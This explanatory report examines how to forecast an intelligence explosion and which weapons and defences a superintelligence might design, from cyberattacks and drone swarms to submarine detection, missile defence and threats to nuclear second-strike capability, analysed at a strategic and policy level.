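Once self-improvement begins, developers can check the growth equation against real results, but only up to the level that AI has reached. Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that whether growth ends in a singularity depends on its whole path, because later growth can offset either a slow or a fast start. Without strong assumptions about the equation, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

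Ord still counts returns above the threshold as limited evidence for one. He suggests also tracking whether those returns are rising or falling, and how far developers can shorten the generation time.

Whether progress is accelerating can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the standard chess rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a player of fixed strength. A forecaster who switches measures partway through could mistake the change of scale for an intelligence explosion.

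An intelligence explosion could also stop short of superintelligence, even if it is real and well measured. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits, and nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. Ord adds that growth could level off much earlier, because of gaps in the training data or limits of the current type of algorithm.

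### Data that companies hold

Some of the missing evidence exists but hasn't been published. Anthropic staff divided the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes and rated how far AI had automated it. Tadepalli needed this kind of breakdown to estimate how quickly AI is taking over research. Because Anthropic published only totals, he had to infer the rate from METR's time horizons and an assumption about how long research tasks are.

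Chan and colleagues say that estimating r properly requires knowing how companies divide research spending among staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI used inside companies or don't specify which figures to report. Researchers at METR (2026) wrote in July that companies had released a lot of useful data over the previous six months but could release much more. They were least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress, the central step in the self-improvement loop.

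Public evidence could also become scarcer. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists milestones that researchers said would change their minds. Two participants named companies keeping their best models for internal use to gain a research advantage. If that happened, outsiders would be unable to test those models when the results mattered most.

Another participant would look for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. Ajeya Cotra estimates that Anthropic may already have reached about that level, yet experts still disagree about whether an explosion is coming. Reaching a milestone may therefore not settle the question, especially if outsiders can only guess whether anyone has reached it.

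### Evidence from partial automation

Forecasters can learn something before full automation. Tadepalli's conditions for an explosion depend on how quickly AI is taking over research tasks and how quickly its running costs are falling, and forecasters can measure both now. The acceleration at Anthropic is also evidence. If AI took over much more of the research and progress didn't speed up, forecasters would have good reason to lower their estimate of r.

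The forecast can improve before self-improvement begins. But today's results come from people and AI working together with a growing supply of chips, and different shortages may appear when AI does all the work. Current estimates of efficiency returns are also so close to the threshold for an explosion that modestly better data wouldn't settle whether one would happen. In Tadepalli's model, returns 6% below the central estimate would be enough to prevent an explosion.

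In his simulations, the most useful of the six inputs to learn is the growth rate of AI efficiency. Knowing its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, which is roughly like moving from a forecast of 50% to either 84% or 16%. Knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The growth of time horizons is probably the most closely watched of the six, but learning it alone would remove almost none of the uncertainty.

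The ranking has a large gap, because Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments. Since that one issue can move r from one side of the threshold to the other, it probably deserves as much attention as efficiency. The following measurements would narrow the forecast most:

1. **Efficiency at fixed performance.** Tadepalli's main source uses the prices of downloadable models that reach a set score on a science test. It finds that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. Divided by the growth in research staff, the ends of that interval give returns of about 0.5 and 2.2. Developers could measure the compute directly on their own models, and record how much research effort each gain took.
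2. **Research with less compute.** Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. If teams with small budgets do nearly as well, scarce chips are less likely to stop the loop.
3. **Results at larger scale.** They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The most informative tests need as much compute as a leading model, so only a few organisations could run them.
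4. **The source of software gains.** Experiments could separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of better training data. If data accounts for most of the progress, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely.
5. **Spending, tasks and generation times.** Companies could report how they divide research spending, which tasks still need people and how long each round of improvement takes. Much of this would require no new experiments, only publication of records that they already keep or could easily start keeping.

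## Which weapons and defences a superintelligence might design

The time a superintelligence would need to design a weapon or defence depends on the field, so a forecaster has to consider each one separately and find its slowest step. Cyber tools for both attack and defence would probably come first. The designs that would upset the nuclear balance most would generally come late.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of advantage that "superweapons" might give a state. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its rivals while their nuclear deterrents stayed intact. It might come from a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, from exotic electromagnetic-pulse devices or from next-generation drones. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance too. Possible routes include a "transparent ocean"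 in which submarines can't hide, AI that locates every mobile missile launcher, and a missile defence that stops retaliation.

The passage doesn't explain how any of these weapons would work, so it is best read as a list of things to check. MacAskill and Moorhouse add atom-by-atom manufacturing in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Both works discuss engineered pathogens.

### Four questions for each candidate

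1. Does known physics allow it? A working example in nature is good evidence that it does.
2. Is it a known idea held back by cost or engineering, or does it need new science?
3. What does someone have to test or build before relying on it?
4. What would counter it, and could the other side get the counter sooner?

A candidate that fails question 1 drops out. The answers to questions 2 and 3 show which of these is the slowest step it can't avoid:

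- software, which an AI can write and test on computers
- modified hardware, where an existing product or production line needs changes
- a new platform, such as a satellite or sensor network that engineers have to develop
- new science, where nobody yet knows whether the thing will work.

Question 4 affects how much the design is worth once it exists.

Testing matters so much because an AI search costs least where its candidates are cheap to check. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, compares two ways of looking for a code-breaking algorithm. A team of six experts might spend a million dollars on one long-shot idea, while AI could generate and test a thousand algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. If the thousand cost $300, each attempt costs 30 cents, so the search is worth running even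 if an AI attempt is three million times less likely to succeed than the team's idea.

That calculation works for code-breaking because a computer can confirm a correct answer almost instantly. Generous and colleagues put shaped explosive charges and new ways to identify undersea vehicles in the same class. Those seem to fit less clearly, since someone eventually has to test-fire the charge or try the sensor at sea.

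### Cyber operations

Cyberattacks easily pass the first two questions. States already carry them out, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. They expect AI to let much smaller groups carry out attacks of that quality. They worry most about power grids and water systems, partly because operators can leave known flaws unfixed for years.

AI is already good at finding software flaws. In an update on a programme to secure widely used software, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities in open-source code and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws and 62.4% as high or critical.

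An attacker would need more than a stock of software flaws to have a superweapon. To disable a whole country's infrastructure at once, it would have to get into many different systems, some with unusual equipment, and it couldn't rehearse on the real ones. A superintelligence could test its tools on copies of common software, but it would need to gather information about the less common systems.

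Better flaw-finding also helps the defender, and how much depends on how good it gets. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe model this and find that when both sides invest more, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit once investment is high enough. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds the same share of them, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker is left with an average of 9 that the defender missed. That number rises to 25 when each side finds 50%, then falls back to 9 when each finds 90%.

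| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker has |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

Moderately capable AI could therefore make software less safe before excellent AI makes it safer. The example assumes that vulnerabilities are fixed instantly, and slower fixes would prolong the period of greater danger. The example also suggests why *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) treats asking how AI shifts the balance as more useful than a single verdict on whether cyberspace favours attackers.

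### What machine-checked proofs cover

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement, which can rule out a whole class of flaws at once, including those nobody has found. It used to be too slow for most software. Verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years.

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem showed that AI could do much of this work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The method had four steps:

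1. The team took fuzz tests that already existed for each library. A fuzz test feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes.
2. Software converted each test into a formal requirement that the program never crash.
3. Claude wrote a proof that the compiled program meets the requirement.
4. A proof checker called Rocq verified the proof.

These proofs cover every input under 64 MB, whereas a fuzz test checks only the inputs it happens to run. The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

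The guarantees are narrower than "123 secure libraries" suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the main conditions. The proofs cover only 239 test entry points, not library functions that the tests never call. They also assume a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a processor type much less common than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers. If the model differs from the real machine, the guarantee may not hold.

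The proofs also show that a program doesn't crash, make a memory error or fail one of its built-in checks, but not that it does the right thing. A login program that accepts every password could pass. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with errors of this kind, which rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic's researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best.

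Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right requirement and model. They work for a company that sells verification, but their point is sound. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

Some of these gaps are already closing. The Anthropic project also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, behaves as its published standard requires. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof to cover a complete run of an x86 program of this kind. A superintelligence could probably extend such work to most important software. People would still have to agree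 on what the software should do, and operators would have to install the proven version.

### Autonomous drone swarms

Armed drones already exist, so a larger and better coordinated swarm needs no new science. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with national security leaders, says that uncrewed systems and digital operations in Ukraine have undermined old assumptions about how well large weapons platforms survive. AI could improve existing types of drone mostly through software, with modest changes to the hardware.

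Insect-sized drones are a bigger step. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that engineers can already build agile winged drones the size of a bumblebee, and that a radio, battery, motors and a lethal payload could fit in a space the size of a large beetle. They calculate that a large aircraft hangar could hold one such drone for every person on Earth.

The calculation gives the volume of a drone measuring 4 by 4 by 2 centimetres as 16 cubic centimetres, but it should be 32. With the correct figure, ten billion drones fill about 320,000 cubic metres, roughly a quarter more than the example hangar can hold. The point about secrecy still stands, because two hangars are hardly more difficult to hide than one.

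Building ten billion working drones would be harder than storing them. A factory making a million a day, for example, would need about 27 years. Even if the parts fit inside a beetle-sized shell, the drone might not be able to fly several kilometres, cope with wind and find its target. Pruet and colleagues list denser batteries among the advances that would make uncrewed systems more capable, which suggests that endurance is still a constraint.

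MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a drone swarm currently costs much less to build and operate than to defend against. Strategists call this comparison the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other side spends. Today's ratio reflects defences that militaries designed for other targets. A superintelligence could also design cheap interceptor drones, which would use many of the same parts and factories as the attacking swarm. Simpler measures, such as fine mesh over windows and air intakes, may work against very small drones.

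### Biological threats and medical countermeasures

The Black Death, a natural pandemic, killed between a third and half of Europe's population. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that engineered pathogens could be worse, and that faster technical progress would reduce the money and expertise needed to make them.

Others doubt that the danger is so close. In March 2025, the US National Academies concluded that AI design tools modelled biological systems too poorly to design self-replicating pathogens from scratch, according to War on the Rocks, a national security publication. That finding is now old for this field, but in August 2026 the lead author of a plan from the research organisation RAND still judged that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", while warning that capabilities were advancing very fast, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*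 (2026).

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, stress that the risk also depends on the user's expertise and intent, on access to laboratories and materials, and on safeguards. On state programmes, a reading list from the Center for Global Security Research (2026) includes an article by Glenn Cross and Seth Carus that disputes alarmist accounts of a biological arms race. These doubts do not rule out that a superintelligence might design biological weapons, but they suggest that design is only part of the work and that laboratory experiments would largely determine how long it takes.

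The defender's main difficulty would remain even if both sides had equally good designs. A 2025 RAND report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, summarised in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), contrasts a virus, which spreads by itself, with a vaccine, which people have to develop, make and deliver. Delay is therefore very harmful. If infections doubled every week, an invented rate, they would grow 32-fold during a five-week response and about 1,000-fold during a ten-week one.

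The RAND report finds three more advantages for attackers. Making a pathogen costs far less than defending a population, attackers can choose one threat while defenders prepare for all of them, and attackers can fail and try again. Defenders have more money and better access to tools and knowledge, though AI could reduce that advantage. The claim about failure seems too strong, because a failed plot can expose the plotters and health authorities can contain an outbreak they didn't prevent. Still, the conclusion that biology favours attack is plausible, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that reaches the same conclusion and suggests AI may increase the attackers' advantage.

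Defenders can shorten the race or avoid it. In War on the Rocks (2026), an RNA biologist whose laboratory contributed to Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine urges Congress to restore recently cut funding for mRNA research and the Pentagon to prioritise mRNA manufacturing for biodefence. Superintelligence could speed up the research, but a country can make vaccines quickly only if the factories are ready before an outbreak.

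Some defences work against many pathogens, so a country can install them before an outbreak and avoid a design race. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend far-UVC lamps, which disinfect indoor air with ultraviolet light, along with stockpiles of advanced protective equipment and systems that detect new pathogens. RAND has studied ways to protect the United States in three scenarios that would overwhelm its existing defences, including a fast-spreading lethal outbreak. RAND's nine-point plan of August 2026 also covers access to dangerous information and materials, early detection of misuse, and deterrence. Most of these measures depend more on money and organisation than on invention.

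### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. The decade to 2040 would then bring a century of progress at the old pace, and the last of the US Navy's planned Columbia-class submarines would face sensors far better than its designers expected. The tenfold figure is an assumption applied to the whole field. Signal analysis might well go ten times faster, but sea trials probably wouldn't.

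A submarine can be detected in several ways, but physics limits them. A steel hull, for instance, disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and far from the hull the disturbance shrinks with the cube of the distance, so a sensor has to be eight times as sensitive to detect the same hull at twice the range. A sensor a thousand times as sensitive would have ten times the range and could search about a hundred times the area, provided that it could separate the hull from background noise.

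AI can first help to pick out magnetic signals from noise and combine them with other kinds of data. Researchers have long worked on this, and it is largely a software problem. Making much better sensors is harder. Superconductors are extremely sensitive to magnetic changes but need intense cooling, so Pruet and colleagues consider what would follow if AI helped to find materials that work at higher temperatures. Nobody had confirmed such a breakthrough by February 2026. Success would take new science, and a navy would then have to build a network of sensors and keep it running at sea.

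Submarine designers could respond with hulls with a weaker magnetic signature, and crews could use decoys or stay in protected waters. A response that requires new submarines may take a long time, but a navy can add decoys to the submarines it already has.

For mobile missiles, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest only that AI might pinpoint all the launchers. The obvious method is for AI to search satellite images, radar data and intercepted communications. That could start with software, but AI can't find a launcher in this data if no sensor has recorded it. Continuous coverage would take many more satellites or aircraft, and the other side could use tunnels and decoys. Neither kind of tracking would by itself end nuclear deterrence, which also depends on what happens to the weapons the attacker misses.

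### Missile defence

Missile interception is a known idea held back by cost and engineering. Hendrycks and colleagues list a comprehensive missile defence as a possible superweapon, but they also note that the US Strategic Defense Initiative failed to produce an impermeable shield during the Cold War despite heavy investment. This failure is evidence that the problem is hard, though the engineers had neither modern computers nor superintelligent help.

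AI could improve the software that tells warheads from decoys and assigns interceptors to targets. It could also design cheaper interceptors. A country would still have to build enough interceptors and the sensors that guide them, and test the system against realistic attacks. The behaviour of a rival's real missiles and decoys would be the hardest part to test, because the rival won't provide them. The rival's natural response would be to add more warheads or better decoys.

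Better defences can also help a state attack. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a nuclear-armed state with highly effective missile defence could strike first without fearing retaliation, so its rivals might attack before the system was ready.

### Atom-by-atom manufacturing

Atomically precise manufacturing would build objects by guiding reactive molecules into exact positions. The engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea, and MacAskill and Moorhouse describe its goal as a 3D printer for almost any stable atomic structure. Such a machine could make computer chips and targeted medicines, but also destructive devices, perhaps including machines that copy themselves.

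People who think physics allows precise molecular assembly cite biology as their main evidence. Cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins from genetic instructions, which shows that at least one form of such assembly works. Synthetic biologists are learning to redesign some of these machines.

General-purpose molecular manufacturing, as Drexler proposed it, hasn't been shown to work. In a published exchange with Drexler in 2003, the chemist Richard Smalley argued that biological machinery works in water, which excludes many materials an engineer would want, and that mechanical "fingers" couldn't control a reaction precisely enough. Drexler rejected this account of his proposal. A superintelligence might find a route that neither of them considered, but someone would have to test it by experiment. A forecaster should treat the technology as new science and give it a wide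 range of dates. If it arrived early, many other estimates would change, because it could speed up the production of almost everything else.

### General technology and economic strength

Pruet and colleagues argue that general-purpose technology and long-run economic strength have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons. The marine chronometer, developed for commercial navigation, let navies reach countries that had been safe from them. Steamships and quinine extended the reach of European armies. A forecast made in 1800 that considered only new weapons would have missed these effects.

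The objection is a strong reason to widen the screening. Better batteries, cheaper energy and automated factories should have their own entries because they affect how many weapons and defences a country can make. As a hypothetical example, a country that can build ten times as many ordinary drones may gain more than one whose drones are 20% better. But the historical pattern has exceptions, such as nuclear weapons, which transformed relations between states within a few years. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to shift both economic power and weaponry.

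An overall judgement about whether AI favours attack or defence is also unlikely to help. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that the same AI system can favour attack in one field and defence in another.

### Inventions that nobody can list

Hendrycks and colleagues end their list with "unknown unknowns". Generous and colleagues, writing in November 2025, knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine US military superiority, but they thought there was "almost no ability to forecast" one and that a state would probably keep such a breakthrough secret.

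AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of complex proteins with an accuracy that came as a surprise. An analyst who had extrapolated the rate of progress before 2016 would not have expected that accuracy until the 2070s, about half a century too late.

People disagree about how often AI will produce surprises of that kind. Pruet and colleagues contrast the Microsoft chief executive's goal of fitting 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25 with a warning from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI could slow science. It could do so by making good predictions from wrong theories, which researchers would then keep using for longer. A superintelligence might be better at noticing a wrong theory, but it would still need experiments to show that another one was right.

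No one can list every weapon or defence a superintelligence might design, so estimates based on the list are lower bounds. If the listed candidates together have a hypothetical 20% chance of yielding a decisive weapon by some date, the overall chance of a decisive weapon by then is higher by an unknown amount. A forecaster should reserve some probability for unlisted inventions and say how much.

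The slowest step in putting an invention to use is easier to predict than the invention. An analyst who didn't foresee AlphaFold could still have known that turning a protein's shape into a drug would take further work, including trials. An unforeseen cyber technique could arrive without warning, but an unforeseen weapon that must be produced in the thousands requires securing materials and factory capacity, which takes time and which rivals may notice.

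### The candidates by slowest step

The table lists some candidates more than once because an early version may need only software, while a more powerful one may need new equipment or discoveries. The rows run roughly from the shortest design interval to the longest. A modest defence in an early row may be ready before the weapon it counters.

| Slowest step | Weapons and sensing | Defences | What has to happen first |
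|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Cyberattacks on common systems; code-breaking; better analysis of existing sensor data | Automated flaw-finding; machine-checked proofs | Tests on computers, plus intelligence about specific targets |
| Modified hardware | Swarms of existing drone types | Interceptor drones; mRNA vaccines; far-UVC lamps and protective equipment; submarine decoys | Trials, and changes to existing products or production lines |
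| New platforms | Insect-sized armed drones; undersea sensor networks; continuous tracking of mobile missiles | Missile defence against a large attack; submarines that are harder to detect | Prototypes, realistic tests and new production lines |
| New science | Sensors based on higher-temperature superconductors; pathogens designed from scratch; weapons from atom-by-atom manufacturing | Medicines and protective materials from atom-by-atom manufacturing | Experiments to find out whether the idea works at all |

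## Testing whether new weapons could defeat nuclear retaliation

A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with a devastating one. Even a state with far better AI has to limit how much it pressures rivals that have this capability. Claims that superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage therefore usually depend on new weapons that could prevent retaliation.

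An analyst can test a claim that a new weapon could defeat nuclear retaliation in three steps: list everything that has to work on the same day, calculate how many warheads would still get through, and compare how long the system takes to build with how long the other side needs to respond. The third step matters most. AI could make a disarming attack on a major nuclear power much cheaper to prepare, but the attacker would probably need years of visible construction, and some good countermeasures take only months.

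### What a disarming attack has to achieve

The attacker has four tasks:

1. Find every silo, bomber, mobile launcher and submarine that could fire back.
2. Hit them all at nearly the same time, before the target can launch.
3. Cut or delay the links that carry launch orders.
4. Intercept whatever survives.

Success at one task makes the others easier. Good interceptors can make up for a missed launcher, and broken command links give the attacker more time to find launchers. But the attack as a whole has to be almost perfect. If 100 warheads survive and interceptors stop 95% of them, five still land, and each could devastate a city. If each interception independently has a 95% chance of success, the chance of stopping all 100 is only 0.6%. For a 90% chance of stopping them all, each interception would have to be 99.9% reliable.

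Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. An attacker that misses a single submarine could therefore leave the target with that many. As an illustration, suppose the target has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding each. There is a 40% chance that at least one escapes.

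Experts disagree about how much retaliation a leader would accept. According to Winter-Levy, the dominant view among academics is that destroying 90% of an arsenal changes little because the remaining 10% would still be devastating. US policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A partly successful system could make threats more credible in a crisis. Decisive advantage requires more than that, so anyone who claims it should state how many warheads the attacker is prepared to let through.

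### The case that AI could succeed

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the expense of stopping nuclear weapons has protected deterrence more than physics has. He starts from the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of an interceptor with the cost of the missile it stops. If an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, the defender spends ten dollars for every dollar its rival spends. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would have the cost advantage.

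That example requires prices to fall a hundredfold, but Pimpale forecasts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. In his example, that would only bring the two sides level.

His longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, makes these assumptions:

- Either the United States or China has a clear lead in AI by the mid-2030s.
- The leader's AI does most programming and much of the engineering and paperwork. It needn't be superintelligent, and the argument doesn't require better robots.
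- The rival's costs fall much less because its AI is worse.
- In the easiest case, the attack comes without warning in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison and only a few submarines are at sea.

The attacker would use radar and laser satellites to look for submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and two layers of missile defence to intercept any surviving missiles. The first layer would be ground-based. The United States now has 44 ground-based interceptors against long-range missiles, which cost about $70 million each and have a 55% chance of hitting a warhead. Pimpale expects AI to cut the price to about $3 million each, so that a country could buy hundreds and fit each with tens of "kill vehicles", the parts that collide with warheads. The second layer would be about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which would cost about $20 billion in total.

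#### Checking the prices

To support the price cut, Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28–48% of their spending, and office work such as finance and legal takes another 21–22%. The remaining 31–51% goes on making and launching the products. If AI did all the research and office work for free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of what they are now. For a tenfold cut, making and launching would also have to cost roughly 70–80% less.

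Some of those savings are plausible, because production costs include engineering work and expensive parts. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 even though its components may cost only a few thousand. Silo construction costs are harder to cut. Each ground-based interceptor now sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials. With one interceptor per silo, the combined cost would fall from $91 million to $24 million, less than a fourfold saving. Pimpale suggests grouping interceptors to spread the construction cost.

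The $20 billion estimate for the orbital layer assumes that 100,000 one-tonne interceptors could be launched for $100 per kilogram and built for $100,000 each, which comes to $10 billion for launch and $10 billion for construction. Both prices are guesses. Launch currently costs about $1,600 per kilogram, and the 1980s plan for a similar system, Brilliant Pebbles, implied $0.9–1.5 million per interceptor in today's money. At those prices, the constellation would cost about $250–310 billion. The United States spends over $800 billion a year on defence, so even this might be affordable over several years. Cheap launch alone wouldn't make the constellation cheap, because analysts expect the interceptors to cost more than launch, as Albon reported in *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025).

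#### Checking the cost-exchange ratio

Limited range is a worse problem for orbital interceptors than price. Each can reach only missiles launched nearby, and it is out of range of any given launch site for most of its orbit. Pimpale assumes that 10,000 interceptors could stop one missile launched from anywhere, so stopping ten fired in quick succession from one place would take 100,000. He also notes that a submarine can carry 10 to 20 missiles and fire about one a minute. By the same reasoning, stopping all the missiles from a submarine carrying 20 would take 200,000 interceptors.

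On Pimpale's figures, each interceptor costs $200,000 to build and launch, so every extra missile in the salvo costs the attacker $2 billion. If only one in twenty missiles survives the first strike, the target has to buy twenty to add one to the salvo. That costs $20 million at Pimpale's example price, a hundredth of what the attacker spends.

The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives a lower requirement of more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18, and many times that for a modern missile that finishes its boost faster. Even 1,600 would cost $320 million. Real missiles cost much more than $1 million, so the actual cost gap would be narrower. But even at Pimpale's prices, orbital interceptors don't clearly reverse the cost-exchange ratio. A rich attacker might still buy them if it expected only one submarine to escape.

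Ground-based interceptors look better, because a few sites can cover a whole country. Pimpale thinks improved versions could stop 320 warheads, carried by 20 missiles with 16 each. Even at today's 55% success rate, ten attempts at each warhead would give about a 90% chance of stopping all 320. That would take 3,200 kill vehicles, which a few hundred interceptors could carry.

This result depends on the ten attempts failing independently. If a decoy fools one kill vehicle, it will probably fool nine more of the same design. Pimpale suggests using lasers to tell decoys from warheads, because a pulse would push a light decoy slightly off course but hardly move a heavy warhead. The attacker would still have to trust that method against decoys it had never seen.

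### The reply from Winter-Levy and Lalwani

Winter-Levy appeared on the podcast with Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official. They agree that AI could help with every part of a disarming attack, but doubt that it could help enough, because the target can respond to each improvement, often with simple technology.

**Submarines.** Even if AI combined data from every kind of sensor, finding submarines would mean searching tens of millions of square miles of noisy water that blocks radar. Underwater drones have limited endurance and can't communicate far without revealing their position. A rival could sabotage sensors in waters it controls, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers to mislead the search.

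Pimpale accepts that no single sensor would be enough to find missile submarines. Laser satellites reach only about 200 metres down and can't penetrate cloud or ice. Both sides cite the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Pimpale replies that a general forecast assumes hiding and finding submarines improve together, whereas AI could put one country many years ahead. A temporary advantage has some precedent, since the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the Cold War.

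**Mobile launchers.** AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers, and narrowing down the search area matters because the attacker has a limited number of warheads to cover it. But the target country can hide roads under netting, drive the launchers faster or build decoys. If a hypothetical country with 100 launchers added 400 convincing decoys, the attacker would have five times as many vehicles to track and destroy. Pimpale agrees that such measures work and take only months, though he expects better sensors to push the target country towards expensive sealed tunnels.

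**Command links.** The US nuclear command network has more than 150 systems, and some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground. Even cutting the links may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander what to do if a nuclear strike has destroyed the country, and Russia has a system called Perimeter for retaliating after an attack on its leaders. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack might buy the attacker time, and Pimpale also expects delay to be its main effect.

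**Missile defence.** A rival can usually add decoys more cheaply than a defender can add interceptors, and it can mislead anyone watching its missile tests. It can also add warheads or deliver them without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo for attacking coasts, and a state could smuggle a nuclear weapon into enemy territory in advance.

The cost of Golden Dome, the current US missile defence programme, is uncertain. The Pentagon estimates $185 billion and the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (2026). Winter-Levy mentioned about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Golden Dome's official aim is also limited, as the title of the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against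 Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) indicates. Pimpale's plan is less demanding than stopping Russia's whole arsenal, because the first strike would already have destroyed most of it.

Perhaps the hardest objection for Pimpale to answer is that nobody can rehearse the attack. An attacker can't try its malware on the rival's real command network without risking a war, or practise sinking every submarine at once. Its simulations are only as good as its knowledge of the rival's secret systems. A president would have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons without having seen the whole plan work.

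### AI that helps the target

The comparison changes if the target also has good AI. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute predicts that superintelligence will speed up the contest between hiding and finding without ending it. AI could insert fake images into satellite feeds, and underwater drones could imitate the signature of a missile submarine. The Carnegie pair cite RAND researcher Edward Geist to make a similar point. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his view that AI may act as a "fog of war machine" and help deterrence survive.

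An attacker that can't tell real submarines from fake ones has a good reason not to strike. But the West Point essay also warns that states unsure of the nuclear balance may build more weapons and spy more aggressively.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is less reassuring about the long run. It argues that nuclear weapons mainly buy time, which helps only a country with enough AI to use that time to protect its forces. The essay therefore reaches different answers for different targets:

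- A US attempt to disarm China would probably fail, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces.
- Russia has a large and varied arsenal but little ability to compete in AI, so its position would weaken over time.
- Smaller nuclear powers have fewer warheads and depend more on other countries, which makes them easier to disarm or coerce.

These are the essay's judgements, not the results of a model, but they are a good reason to specify the target country in any claim of decisive advantage. A system's ability to stop a few North Korean missiles is little evidence that it could stop a Russian attack.

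The essay also describes a way around deterrence. A much stronger state could make a series of small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war to its rival. That might work, but the stronger state would have to guess its rival's limit. Winter-Levy is sceptical that economic strength would be enough. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power, yet they have had little success making it give up things it cares about.

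### What the Columbia-class example leaves out

Pruet and colleagues make a strong case that discovery could overtake military planning. In their scenario, undersea sensing advances ten times faster, making a century of progress between 2030 and 2040. They calculate that this would take the science 50 years beyond the level expected when the last of the 12 Columbia-class submarines retires, which implies retirement in about 2080. That submarine would not yet have made its first deployment by 2040.

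On the same assumption, the science that planners expected in 2080 would arrive in 2035. This is a danger for any weapon that has to last for decades. Engineers fix much of a submarine's design before it goes to sea, for example, and Pimpale estimates that a new submarine would take five to seven years even if advanced AI did almost all of the design and engineering.

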